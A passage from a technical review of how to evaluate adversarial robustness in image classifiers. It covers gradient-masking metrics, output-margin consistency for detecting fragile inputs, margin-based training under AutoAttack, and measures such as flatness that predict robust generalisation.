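| Product of the layers' norms | 213% | 997% | 32% | 9% |

LipSDP, a method based on convex optimisation, gives the tightest bound of the four methods on one kind of network and the second loosest on the other. Jordan and Dimakis also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that any fast algorithm will misestimate the true Lipschitz constant on some networks by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

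Certified distances are hard to use for comparing training methods because the bounds can be loose. If one network has a certified distance of 0.01 for an image and another has 0.02, the second may be more robust, or its bound may just be tighter. The comparison is conclusive only if the ranges between each network's certified distance and its smallest known successful attack don't overlap. For example, if an attack changes the first network's prediction at 0.015, the second network is more robust on that image.

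### Measuring gradient masking directly

A different approach is to measure whether the gradients are misleading, and so whether gradient-based results are reliable. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, proposed several such metrics and tested them on CIFAR-10 networks with known failures. Some of the metrics need an attack, but they use its path rather than its success rate.

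The table shows four of the metrics at a budget of 8/255. The FGSM–PGD cosine is the cosine between the perturbations from the two attacks. PGD collinearity is the average cosine between the perturbations after successive PGD steps. Linearisation error is the relative error of a linear approximation to the top class's score. The number after each training attack is its budget in units of 1/255, and the accuracies are in per cent.

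| Training | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 |
| FGSM, 8, healthy | 33.5 | 26.0 | 0.024 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| FGSM, 8, collapsed | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.397 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 |
| FGSM, 16 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.742 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 11.28 |
| Step-LL, 8 | 31.5 | 21.0 | 0.052 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 1.06 |
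| Step-LL, 16 | 57.0 | 1.5 | 0.239 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 2.65 |
| PGD, 8 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PGD, 16 | 39.0 | 33.0 | 0.008 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The metrics separate failed networks from healthy ones, but not single-step from multi-step training. The healthy FGSM network has a cosine of 0.70, and the PGD network with the same budget has a cosine of 0.72. The three failed single-step networks have cosines of 0.22 or below.

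The network with standard training has as low a cosine as the collapsed one, so a low cosine identifies a failure only if the evaluator already knows the network was adversarially trained. A high cosine doesn't prove robustness either. A network that Gomes trained with a penalty on the gradients of its scores had a cosine of 0.67 but only 10.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its gradients led to adversarial examples, and it had many of them.

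The cosine is also less reliable when PGD fails. Gomes included the defence by Zhang and Xu, whose robustness had been overestimated by 35 points under cross-entropy attacks in the AutoAttack tests. It had 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 39.0% under AutoAttack. Its cosine of 0.45 was well below the 0.65 to 0.77 of most other published defences, but far above that of a collapsed network. Its gradient norm of 0.022 looked normal. Of these metrics, the linearisation error of 2.97 was the clearest sign of a problem.

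A fifth metric, which compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the boundary point found by DeepFool, did worst. It gave 0.79 for the failed network trained with FGSM at 16/255 and 0.81 for the PGD network at the same budget.

Gomes's preprint still contains drafting notes, and its accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of only about 200 images. The large differences are probably real, but the exact values are a poor basis for a threshold. Gomes also expects the values to vary with the architecture and recommends first measuring a network of the same design that is known to be robust.

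### Newer scores based on the network's outputs

Two scores from 2025 use the outputs of a network's neurons instead of its gradients. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) perturb the input and measure how much the outputs of selected neurons change. They treat a smaller change as a sign of greater robustness. If the perturbations are random, the score can miss a narrow direction in which the network is fragile, for the same reason CLEVER can.

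Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, don't perturb the input at all. Their Robustness Difference Index represents each clean image by a list of numbers, one per class, taken from near the end of the network. It then compares two averages: the distance from each image to the centre of its predicted class (IntraD), and the distance from each class centre to the centre of them all (InterD). The score is

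RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the classes form tight, well-separated groups. It doesn't change when all the numbers it is computed from are multiplied by a constant, which is an advantage over the raw output margin. Computing it took an average of 4.4 seconds per network, compared with 133 seconds for the PGD attack.

Song and colleagues tested RDI on standard and PGD-trained versions of several architectures, using five image datasets. Almost all the PGD-trained networks had higher scores than their standard counterparts. Ranking the standard networks by RDI also gave the same order as ranking them by average accuracy under four attacks. This second result is weaker evidence because some of the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025 with a budget of 0.1, so it could move a pixel by only a quarter of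 the budget from its starting point.

RDI also gives the same score to any two classifiers with the same outputs on clean images, however differently they behave on perturbed ones. The fragile and robust versions of the one-dimensional example would therefore score the same. Higher scores after PGD training may reflect a side effect of that training which other methods don't share. Song and colleagues didn't test FGSM-trained networks, on which the score could fail badly. Clean accuracy rises during catastrophic overfitting, and if the classes also become better separated, RDI would rise while the network loses its robustness.

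## Using the output margin to find fragile inputs

A classifier computes its output margin with every prediction, so no robustness score takes less additional computation. If the inputs with the smallest margins were also the closest to the decision boundary, a developer could flag fragile predictions without running an attack or computing a gradient. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the margin as a common criterion for choosing which training images to perturb in selective adversarial training.

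### Why a larger margin can mean a shorter distance

Suppose an input moves in a straight line to the nearest point on the boundary. Its margin falls from m to zero over the distance d, so

d = m / s,

where s is the average slope of the margin along that line. The margin ranks inputs correctly if s is about the same for all of them, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes. In a deep network, the slope can differ from input to input.

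For example, input A has a margin of 4 and a slope of 200, and input B has a margin of 2 and a slope of 40. A is 4/200 = 0.02 from the boundary and B is 2/40 = 0.05 from it. A has twice the margin but is less than half as far from the boundary. At a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), A is fragile and B is robust.

Rescaling can also put the margins in any order, whatever the inputs' distances from the decision boundary. If each input's scores are multiplied by a positive number that depends on the input, the predicted labels don't change, so the distances don't either.

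The Lipschitz guarantee behind CLEVER, which *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also uses, doesn't solve this if one constant must cover all inputs. If that constant is 200, the guaranteed distances are 0.02 for A and 0.01 for B. Both guarantees are correct, but they rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

Dividing each margin by its own gradient norm gives the right order here, but it can fail when the slope changes on the way to the boundary. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, separate the two effects. They measure everything in units of the fall in margin that the gradient predicts for the full budget, so rescaling the scores has no effect. An input survives PGD if

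λ + κ − 1 − ρ > 0,

where λ is the clean margin, κ is how far FGSM falls short of the predicted fall, and ρ is how much further PGD lowers the margin. In the one-dimensional example, the predicted fall is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, so λ = 1/0.3 = 3.3. That suggests a distance of more than three times the budget. But κ is 1.4 and ρ is 5.9 at the worst point, so the sum is −2.2 and the input fails.

Huang and colleagues found the same effect in an ordinary vision transformer. They compared images with λ between 1 and 4 whose margin fell about as much under ten-step PGD as the gradient predicted. When FGSM alone had produced most of that fall, 91.7% of the images survived 200-step PGD, compared with only 33.3% when FGSM had fallen short and PGD had made up the difference. Multi-step adversarial training usually makes the loss more linear, so such cases should be less common.

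### Margin consistency

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues write margin consistency as a condition on every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂:

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂).

They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for using the margin to detect fragile inputs. A network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε, there is a margin threshold that perfectly separates the inputs within ε of the boundary from the rest.

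To prove the first part, we can set the threshold to the margin of the fragile input farthest from the boundary. Because margins and distances have the same order, every fragile input has a margin at or below the threshold and every robust input has a larger one. For the second part, if two inputs are in the wrong order, like A and B, then at a budget between their distances, A is fragile and B is robust, but any threshold high enough to flag A also flags B.

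The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. No real network satisfies the condition perfectly, so in practice it matters how close a network comes. Ngnawé and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, the share of input pairs that margin and distance put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means that margin and distance order 87.5% of pairs the same way.

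### Results on robustly trained networks

The main experiments covered 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, mostly from RobustBench. To estimate distances, Ngnawé and colleagues ran the FAB attack on all 10,000 test images with no limit on perturbation size. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images with distances above 8/255 to accuracy under AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. These small differences support the estimates as a whole at that budget, though individual estimates could still be too high.

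They also tested ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for Euclidean perturbations, and five ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each. The detection score in the table pairs each fragile input with each robust one and gives the percentage of pairs in which the fragile input has the smaller margin. False alarms are the percentage of robust inputs flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of the fragile ones. The budgets are 8/255 for the first four rows, 0.5 for the Euclidean networks and 4/255 for ImageNet.

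| Networks | Number | Kendall's τ | Detection score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, without the next two | 17 | 0.68–0.82 | 93.0–97.9 | 13.3–32.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues | 1 | 0.28 | 67.5 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | 1 | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 0.74–0.85 | 94.4–98.0 | 12.4–30.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 10 | 0.66–0.80 | 95.6–99.0 | 5.5–21.9 |
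| ImageNet | 5 | 0.63–0.78 | 91.0–96.3 | 24.9–36.5 |

On most of these networks, the margin is good for choosing which inputs to examine more closely. It is less suitable for making a final decision about whether a single input is fragile, because a threshold that catches 95% of fragile inputs typically also flags between an eighth and a third of the robust ones.

The margin threshold doesn't carry over from one network to another. Catching 95% of fragile inputs required a threshold of 1.20 on one ResNet-18 and 11.04 on another.

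Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the margin identifies fragile inputs when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. The last layer is linear, so the margin is nearly proportional to the distance from the boundary in the features it receives. Replacing the margin with the exact feature distance raised τ by at most 0.04, so when the margin performs poorly, the cause is more likely to be the mapping from input to features. Consistent with this, the distance each adversarial example moved in the features correlated with the distance it moved in the input, and this correlation was weakest in the two networks with low τ.

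### Where the margin failed

Robust accuracy doesn't predict whether the output margin can be used to find fragile inputs. The network by Xu and colleagues has 63.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, one of the highest figures in the study, but a τ of only 0.43. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 with 36.91% accuracy has a τ of 0.75.

Poor distance estimates are unlikely to explain the result for Ding and colleagues' network. In Croce and Hein's tests of that network, FAB alone came within about one point of AutoAttack's combined figure.

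Both failed networks were trained with methods that explicitly try to increase the distance from each image to the boundary. Such training could reduce the slope most for the images that started closest to the boundary, so that their distances grow without a matching rise in margin. Two networks are too few to establish this. A Euclidean network that also appears to be by Ding and colleagues had a τ of 0.66, the lowest in its group but high enough to be useful.

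As a fix, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to predict a pseudo-margin from the classifier's features. They used 5,000 training images, with distances estimated by an attack, and held back 1,000 of them for validation.

| Network | Score | Kendall's τ | Detection score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Output margin | 0.28 | 67.5 | 82.6 |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5 | 51.1 |
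| Xu and colleagues | Output margin | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7 | 33.0 |

The features therefore contain information about distance that is missing from the margin. The repair brought Xu and colleagues' network close to the weaker margin-consistent networks, but on Ding and colleagues' network it still flagged half of the robust inputs as fragile.

### Margin-based training under AutoAttack

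Training for larger margins doesn't reliably produce robustness either. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compared two methods on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a convolutional network. The simpler one, by Elsayed and colleagues, estimates each image's distance to the decision boundary as the margin divided by its gradient norm, and penalises distances below a chosen minimum. The other, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) by Xu and colleagues, finds the boundary with FAB, penalises the shortest distances most, and calculates more accurately how each parameter update will change the distance.

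Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simpler method one at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent at 8/255 for the version of each method that did best under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsayed | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| Elsayed, after a period of standard training | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
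| The same, with DyART's exponential penalty | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| Elsayed, with distances from FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The simpler method with an exponential penalty leads DyART by 16 points under Auto-PGD but has almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues still conclude that the initial standard training and the exponential penalty improve robustness. The AutoAttack results don't support this, because the gains came almost entirely from adversarial examples that Auto-PGD missed.

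A likely cause is that the simpler method treats the gradient norm as a constant to save computation, so its updates push the scores apart without directly reducing the slope. Larger scores alone don't move the boundary, but they do weaken cross-entropy attacks.

DyART can fail too. The DyART network with the highest clean accuracy, 84.89%, had 18.77% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack. Even when DyART succeeds, the margin may poorly predict which inputs are fragile, as the network by Xu and colleagues shows.

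### Single-step training and later tests

Ngnawé and colleagues trained some of the networks themselves, using PGD training, TRADES, MART and two forms of logit pairing, which encourages similar scores for pairs of images. The rest came from a wide range of published defences. The paper doesn't identify any network as single-step-trained or report how many gradient steps each training attack took. One ImageNet network was probably trained with a single-step attack. The paper gives no reference for it, but its label and scores suggest that it is the ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM from a random start. Its τ of 0.78 was the highest among the five ImageNet networks.

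If that identification is right, the margin can find fragile inputs after single-step training that hasn't collapsed. Pan observed that images with small margins tended to lose their robustness first, which also suggests this. But the evidence is limited, and the CIFAR results may not apply to FGSM-trained networks.

After a collapse, the margin can't separate fragile inputs from robust ones at the training budget. If accuracy under AutoAttack is zero, every correctly classified input is fragile. A threshold chosen before the collapse would still label inputs with large margins as robust.

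Later uses of the term "margin consistency" don't always test the same relation. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation for a classifier of lung tissue images. These figures measure how well the network's features agree with its scores, not whether a small margin means that a small change to the image would alter the diagnosis.

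### Checking the relation on a new network

A developer can test the relation by attacking a small sample of images. Ngnawé and colleagues used 500 random images to choose a margin threshold, then estimated robust accuracy as the share of all test images that the network classified correctly with a margin above that threshold. The average error was between 0.8 and 3.1 percentage points on the margin-consistent CIFAR networks, and 14.7 and 11.1 points on the other two.

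For estimating robust accuracy, this is only slightly better than running AutoAttack on 500 images, which would have an average error of about 1.8 points at a robust accuracy of 50%. The sample is more useful for deciding whether to trust the margin on individual inputs.

About 1,000 held-out images are enough for this. The evaluator should run FAB on each one with several restarts and no distance limit, and keep the shortest perturbation that changes the label. To check these distances, the evaluator should then run AutoAttack on the same images at the intended budget. If it succeeds on a correctly classified image whose estimated distance is larger than the budget, the estimate is too large. If there are more than a few such errors, the distances are a poor reference, and if the network was trained with a single-step attack, the errors may be a sign of gradient masking.

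The developer should next compute τ. For 1,000 images and a τ of 0.75, the standard error is at most 0.03, which is small enough to tell the successful networks in the study from the failed ones. But τ covers all distances, and the developer usually cares about one budget. A better test for one budget is to choose a threshold that catches 95% of the fragile images in half of the sample, then count the missed images and false alarms in the other half. If half of the images are fragile, the measured miss rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The developer should also compute τ within each class, because it varied widely between classes on Ding and colleagues' network.

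If the margin fails this test, dividing it by its gradient norm may help. This takes only one backward pass and can be tested on the same sample. A learned pseudo-margin is the next option, but it requires attacking several thousand more images.

The developer should repeat the check after any further training and whenever the kind of input changes. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that very long training can pull the features of each class towards a single point, which could erase the information about distance to the boundary. They also tested only images from the same source as the training data. FAB's adversarial examples had very small margins, but FAB stops just across the boundary. An attacker who knows the threshold can push an image further until its margin is large again, so even when a model passes the check, the margin doesn't reliably detect inputs that someone has already altered.

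## Predicting which trained model will be more robust on new data

A developer with several adversarially trained networks, or several checkpoints of one, may want to know which will best withstand attacks on new images. The direct way to find out is to run a strong attack on held-out images. Researchers have also looked for properties that predict the result and can be computed from only a network's weights and training images. A reliable predictor would be useful when held-out data is scarce, and could show what training should aim for.

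### Robust overfitting and the robust generalisation gap

High accuracy under attack on training images doesn't guarantee the same on new ones. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD at 8/255 for 150 epochs. Shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 60, the adversarial loss began to rise on test images while it kept falling on training images. The final network had 89.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on training images but only 37.2% on test images. Stopping early would have given 45.4% on test images.

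This is robust overfitting. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the training attack still works, but the network's resistance to it no longer carries over to new images. The robust generalisation gap is

gap = accuracy under attack on training images − accuracy under attack on test images,

which is 52.1 percentage points for this network.

A small gap between training and test accuracy under attack doesn't mean a network is robust. A network with standard training has almost no accuracy under attack on either set of images, so its gap is close to zero. The same is true after a collapse. The gap can also mislead when both networks are fairly robust. In the same experiments, a network trained with Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that favours flat minima, had a gap of 12.5 points and 41.4% test accuracy under attack. One trained with TRADES, which penalises differences between clean and perturbed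 outputs, had a larger gap of 40.9 points but a higher test accuracy under attack of 43.3%. Wen and colleagues similarly found that, on clean images, a larger training budget narrowed the gap between training and test loss while test accuracy fell.

### Measures borrowed from ordinary generalisation

Most of the candidate predictors come from research on why networks with standard training perform well on new data. Some theoretical bounds on test error are tighter when the output margins on training images are large and the weights are small. The argument for flatness is that the test loss, as a function of the weights, looks like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A small shift hardly changes the loss at a flat minimum but can raise it a lot at a sharp one.

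*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared many generalization measures on networks with different depths, batch sizes and other settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) then found that none of the measures it tested was reliable across both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and that average correlations had hidden some failures.

Adversarial training also minimises an average loss over the training images, so researchers could replace the ordinary loss in these arguments with the adversarial one. *S2O* (2026), for example, starts from a margin loss, the share of images on which the correct class does not lead every other class by more than a chosen amount, and then defines a robust version for adversarial training. But a valid bound may still be too loose to rank real networks, so researchers also need to test the measures on trained models.

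### A grid of 1,344 networks

The largest test is by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, covering every combination of these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, two sizes of wide residual network |
| Training method | Standard, PGD-style adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
| Steps in the training attack | 1 or 10 |
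| Optimiser | Ordinary gradient descent, with or without adversarial weight perturbation |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 or 256 |
| Image augmentation, extra data, early stopping | Each with or without |

MART puts extra emphasis on misclassified images. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the weights in a harmful direction during training, to steer the network towards flatter minima. The number of attack steps doesn't apply to standard training, so the grid contains 192 standard networks, 576 trained with one attack step and 576 trained with ten.

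Kim and colleagues computed each measure on the training images and estimated the gap with ten-step PGD. The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks had 100% accuracy under attack on training images, but none exceeded 65% on test images.

They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, here over pairs of models instead of pairs of inputs. Four invented models show how the result can depend on which pairs are included:

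| Model | Training method | Augmentation | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | TRADES | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| B | TRADES | No | 6 | 20 |
| C | PGD | Yes | 1 | 40 |
| D | PGD | No | 2 | 50 |

The measure ranks A and B correctly, as well as C and D, but it misranks all four pairs with different training methods. Overall, τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33, but τ = 1 within each training method. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

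Earlier work used an average called ψ, which changes one choice and holds all the others fixed. For the training method, ψ compares A with C and B with D, and equals −1. But ψ varied widely across the grid for every measure, so Kim and colleagues added π, which holds one choice fixed and lets the rest vary. With the training method fixed, π equals 1. Some of the variation in ψ is unavoidable. The training attack has only two possible step counts, so each correlation in that column of ψ compares just two networks and must be +1 or −1.

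### Results for each measure

The table shows τ over the whole grid. The middle column includes only networks with an average cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on PGD-perturbed training images, which excludes those that never became robust. A positive value means that a higher measure goes with a larger gap in the first two columns and with higher test accuracy under attack in the last.

| Measure on training images | Gap, all networks | Gap, low-loss networks | Test accuracy under attack |
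|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, PGD images | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.58 |
| Probability margin, PGD images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Probability margin, clean images | 0.24 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| Difference between clean and perturbed outputs | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.45 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
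| Sharpness of the clean loss | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Average sharpness of the adversarial loss | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Weight-gradient norm | 0.07 | −0.34 | 0.37 |

The loss and the average margin on perturbed training images best predict the gap, which Kim and colleagues define as training accuracy under attack minus test accuracy. They conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation. But part of the correlation between these two measures and the gap follows from that definition, because a low loss on perturbed training images nearly always means high training accuracy under attack.

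Across the grid, networks with larger margins on perturbed images had larger gaps but were also more accurate under attack on test images (last column). A developer who chose the network with the smallest margin to avoid overfitting would usually choose a less robust one. A rank correlation can't show a turning point, but the relation seems to reverse at the largest margins, since the most robust networks had an average loss between 0.5 and 1.0, not close to zero.

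The average margin on clean images predicts test accuracy under attack poorly (τ = −0.14). These margins are differences between class probabilities, so they also depend on how confident the training method makes the network. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which PGD training and TRADES gave similar robustness but very different margins. A margin can therefore rank inputs well within one network but fail to rank different networks.

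Weight norms are comparable only within one architecture. The logarithm of the product of the layers' Frobenius norms was roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for one of the wide networks. With the architecture fixed, this measure's correlation with the gap rose from 0.18 to 0.37, and the correlation for the distance between the initial and final weights rose from 0.18 to 0.32. The path norm, computed by feeding an input of all ones through the network with every weight squared, was more useful, especially among low-loss networks, but its correlation with test accuracy was almost zero.

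In this grid, networks with smaller input gradients had larger gaps, although a small gradient is usually a good sign. This is probably because an overfitted network is very confident on its training images, which shrinks the cross-entropy gradient there. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still −0.35 when Kim and colleagues compared only networks with nearly the same loss on PGD images. They suggest penalising the gradient norm to improve generalisation, but this doesn't follow from their correlation, because a penalty would make the norm smaller, and smaller norms went with larger gaps in their data.

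The gap was also much easier to predict than test accuracy. In linear regressions on the low-loss networks, the loss on PGD images together with one other measure explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap. For test accuracy, the best pair explained 48%, and most pairs explained less than 25%.

### Boundary thickness

Yang and colleagues proposed boundary thickness as a better measure than the margin. It is measured along the straight line between an image x and an adversarial example x*. At each point on the line, the classifier assigns one probability to the class it predicts for x and another to the class it predicts for x*. Boundary thickness is the length of the part of the line where the first probability minus the second lies between two limits, which Kim and colleagues set at 0 and 0.75.

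For example, suppose the two images are 1 apart and the difference falls steadily from 0.9 to −0.8 along the line between them. It lies between the limits for 0.75/1.7 = 44% of the way, so the thickness is 0.44. If the difference fell from 0.9 to −0.8 within a hundredth of the line, the thickness would be 0.0044.

Yang and colleagues reported that networks with thinner boundaries tend to have larger gaps, but they compared only networks trained with PGD-style adversarial training. When Kim and colleagues included standard training, TRADES and MART, the correlation was only −0.02. It was strong when they looked only at PGD-style training. Among low-loss networks, it was −0.50 overall and averaged −0.61 when calculated separately for each training method. Boundary thickness is therefore best for comparing networks that were trained the same way and are all reasonably robust.

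### Tests on published networks

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The loss, the average probability margin and the input-gradient norm each had an absolute correlation of at least 0.25 with the gap on all three datasets. The correlations for weight norms again depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, the path norm's correlation with the gap was 0.09 overall but 0.55 among networks with the same architecture.

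They also checked the attack by comparing ten-step PGD with AutoAttack on 30 of the published CIFAR-10 networks. The gaps under the two attacks were almost proportional, with two exceptions. One was the network by Ding and colleagues. Cross-entropy attacks had already overestimated its robustness in Croce and Hein's tests. The main grid, which covers only CIFAR-10, residual networks and l-infinity perturbations, has not been checked this way.

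### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Stutz and colleagues found a much stronger relation between flatness and robustness than Kim and colleagues did. They perturb the weights w by ν and measure how much the adversarial loss rises:

F = average over ν of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ; w + ν) ] − max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ; w).

A lower F means a flatter loss. The measurement averages over ten random weight perturbations and 1,000 test images, with a new 20-step PGD attack for each perturbed network. Reusing the original adversarial examples would underestimate the loss, because those examples target the unperturbed weights.

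A simpler measure would be the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, but rescaling can change the curvature without changing any prediction. When Stutz and colleagues scaled up the weights of their baseline network, its largest curvature fell from 1,990 to 505. When they scaled the weights down, it rose to 7,936. The network was equally robust in all three cases. To correct for this, they limit the perturbation of each layer l in proportion to that layer's own weights:

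‖ν⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ ξ ‖w⁽ˡ⁾‖, with ξ = 0.5.

If someone doubles the weights, the allowed perturbation doubles too, and F stays the same.

Across Stutz and colleagues' networks, F had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.87 with the adversarial loss on test images. A worst-case version, which uses the most harmful weight perturbation within a much smaller neighbourhood, had a correlation of only 0.54. For flatness of the clean loss, the correlation with the adversarial loss was 0.27, which may help explain why sharpness of the clean loss did so badly in the larger grid.

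The correction for rescaling does not account for confidence. Doubling only the last layer's weights doubles all the scores without changing the labels. On misclassified images, it also roughly doubles both the loss and F, so differences in confidence alone could produce some of the correlation. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident, is consistent with this explanation. It reduced F from 1.21 to 0.65 but raised test accuracy under AutoAttack only from 37.2% to 38.8%.

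### Where the two studies disagree

Stutz and colleagues mostly compare F with the test loss, whereas Kim and colleagues mostly compare their measures with the gap in accuracy. The results that Stutz and colleagues list for 19 networks allow a closer comparison. Across these networks, Kendall's τ between F and test accuracy under attack is −0.49, similar to the −0.42 that Kim and colleagues found with nearly the same measure. In both studies, networks with a flatter adversarial loss tended to be more robust on test images.

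The two studies found opposite relationships between flatness and the gap. τ is 0.67 for the 19 networks, so flatter networks had smaller gaps, but it is −0.36 in the larger grid. The networks with standard training explain part of the difference, because they have almost no gap and no robustness. Among low-loss networks, the correlation shrinks to −0.15, still far from 0.67. Early stopping doesn't explain the rest, since the low-loss correlation was about −0.17 both with and without it. Another difference is that Kim and colleagues measured flatness on training images, where an overfitted network may look flatter than on test images. But Stutz and colleagues also found that flatness on training images predicted the test loss, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

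Flatness of the adversarial loss is better supported as a sign of test robustness than of a small gap between training and test robustness. It is slow to compute because each weight perturbation needs its own PGD attack. If the evaluator has test images, attacking the unperturbed network on them takes less computation and measures robustness directly.

### Newer results on flatness

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined why flatness should matter at all. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, study the last layer, where they can write a measure of sharpness exactly:

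κ = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

Here W is the last layer's weights, h the features it receives and pⱼ the probability of class j. For two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 99%, whether or not that class is correct. Walter and colleagues found that attacks often move an image out of a sharp region into a large, flat one where the network is confidently wrong. They conclude that flatness can limit how fast the loss rises close to an input but can't rule out adversarial examples further away.

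In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found an error in the guarantee that Walter and colleagues derive from this measure. Their proof assumes that if the average loss is at a minimum, each example's loss is too. In his counterexample, the training set contains the same input three times, twice with one label and once with another. The best classifier gives the first label a probability of 2/3, which minimises the average loss but not the loss of any single example. A 1% change to the input then raises the loss of one example by more than 210 times the amount the guarantee allows.

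Opazo also shows that κ can change without changing the network's predictions. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but ‖W‖ can become arbitrarily large. This would also affect F, because larger weights allow larger perturbations. The effect should be small in normally trained networks, since the cross-entropy gradients of the classes sum to zero, so training never adds such a shift.

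Even a reliable correlation wouldn't prove that flatness causes robustness. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) studied standard training on tasks where networks first memorise the data and generalise only much later. Flatness was related to how quickly networks generalised, but it did not determine which ones did, because some flat networks had only memorised the data.

AWP comes closer to a causal test for adversarial training because it changes flatness deliberately. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, it reduced F from 1.21 to 0.35 and raised test accuracy under attack from 37.2% to 45.7%. But with early stopping, the ordinary network reached 45.4% and the AWP network 46.4%. Most of AWP's benefit therefore came from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping does almost as well.

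### Networks trained with a single step

Single-step training is well represented in the larger grid, but Kim and colleagues report only averages over the different step counts. With the step count fixed, the correlation between the loss on PGD images and the gap weakened from −0.78 to −0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.40. This could mean the measure fails after single-step training, or just that the average includes the networks with standard training as a third group.

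The results for low-loss networks favour the second explanation. Networks with standard training are very unlikely to meet the loss limit, so this group probably consists almost entirely of networks with one-step or ten-step training. The loss on PGD images has an average correlation of −0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so it must work about equally well after either kind of training. The same holds for the path norm, at 0.62 ± 0.02, and boundary thickness, at −0.57 ± 0.01.

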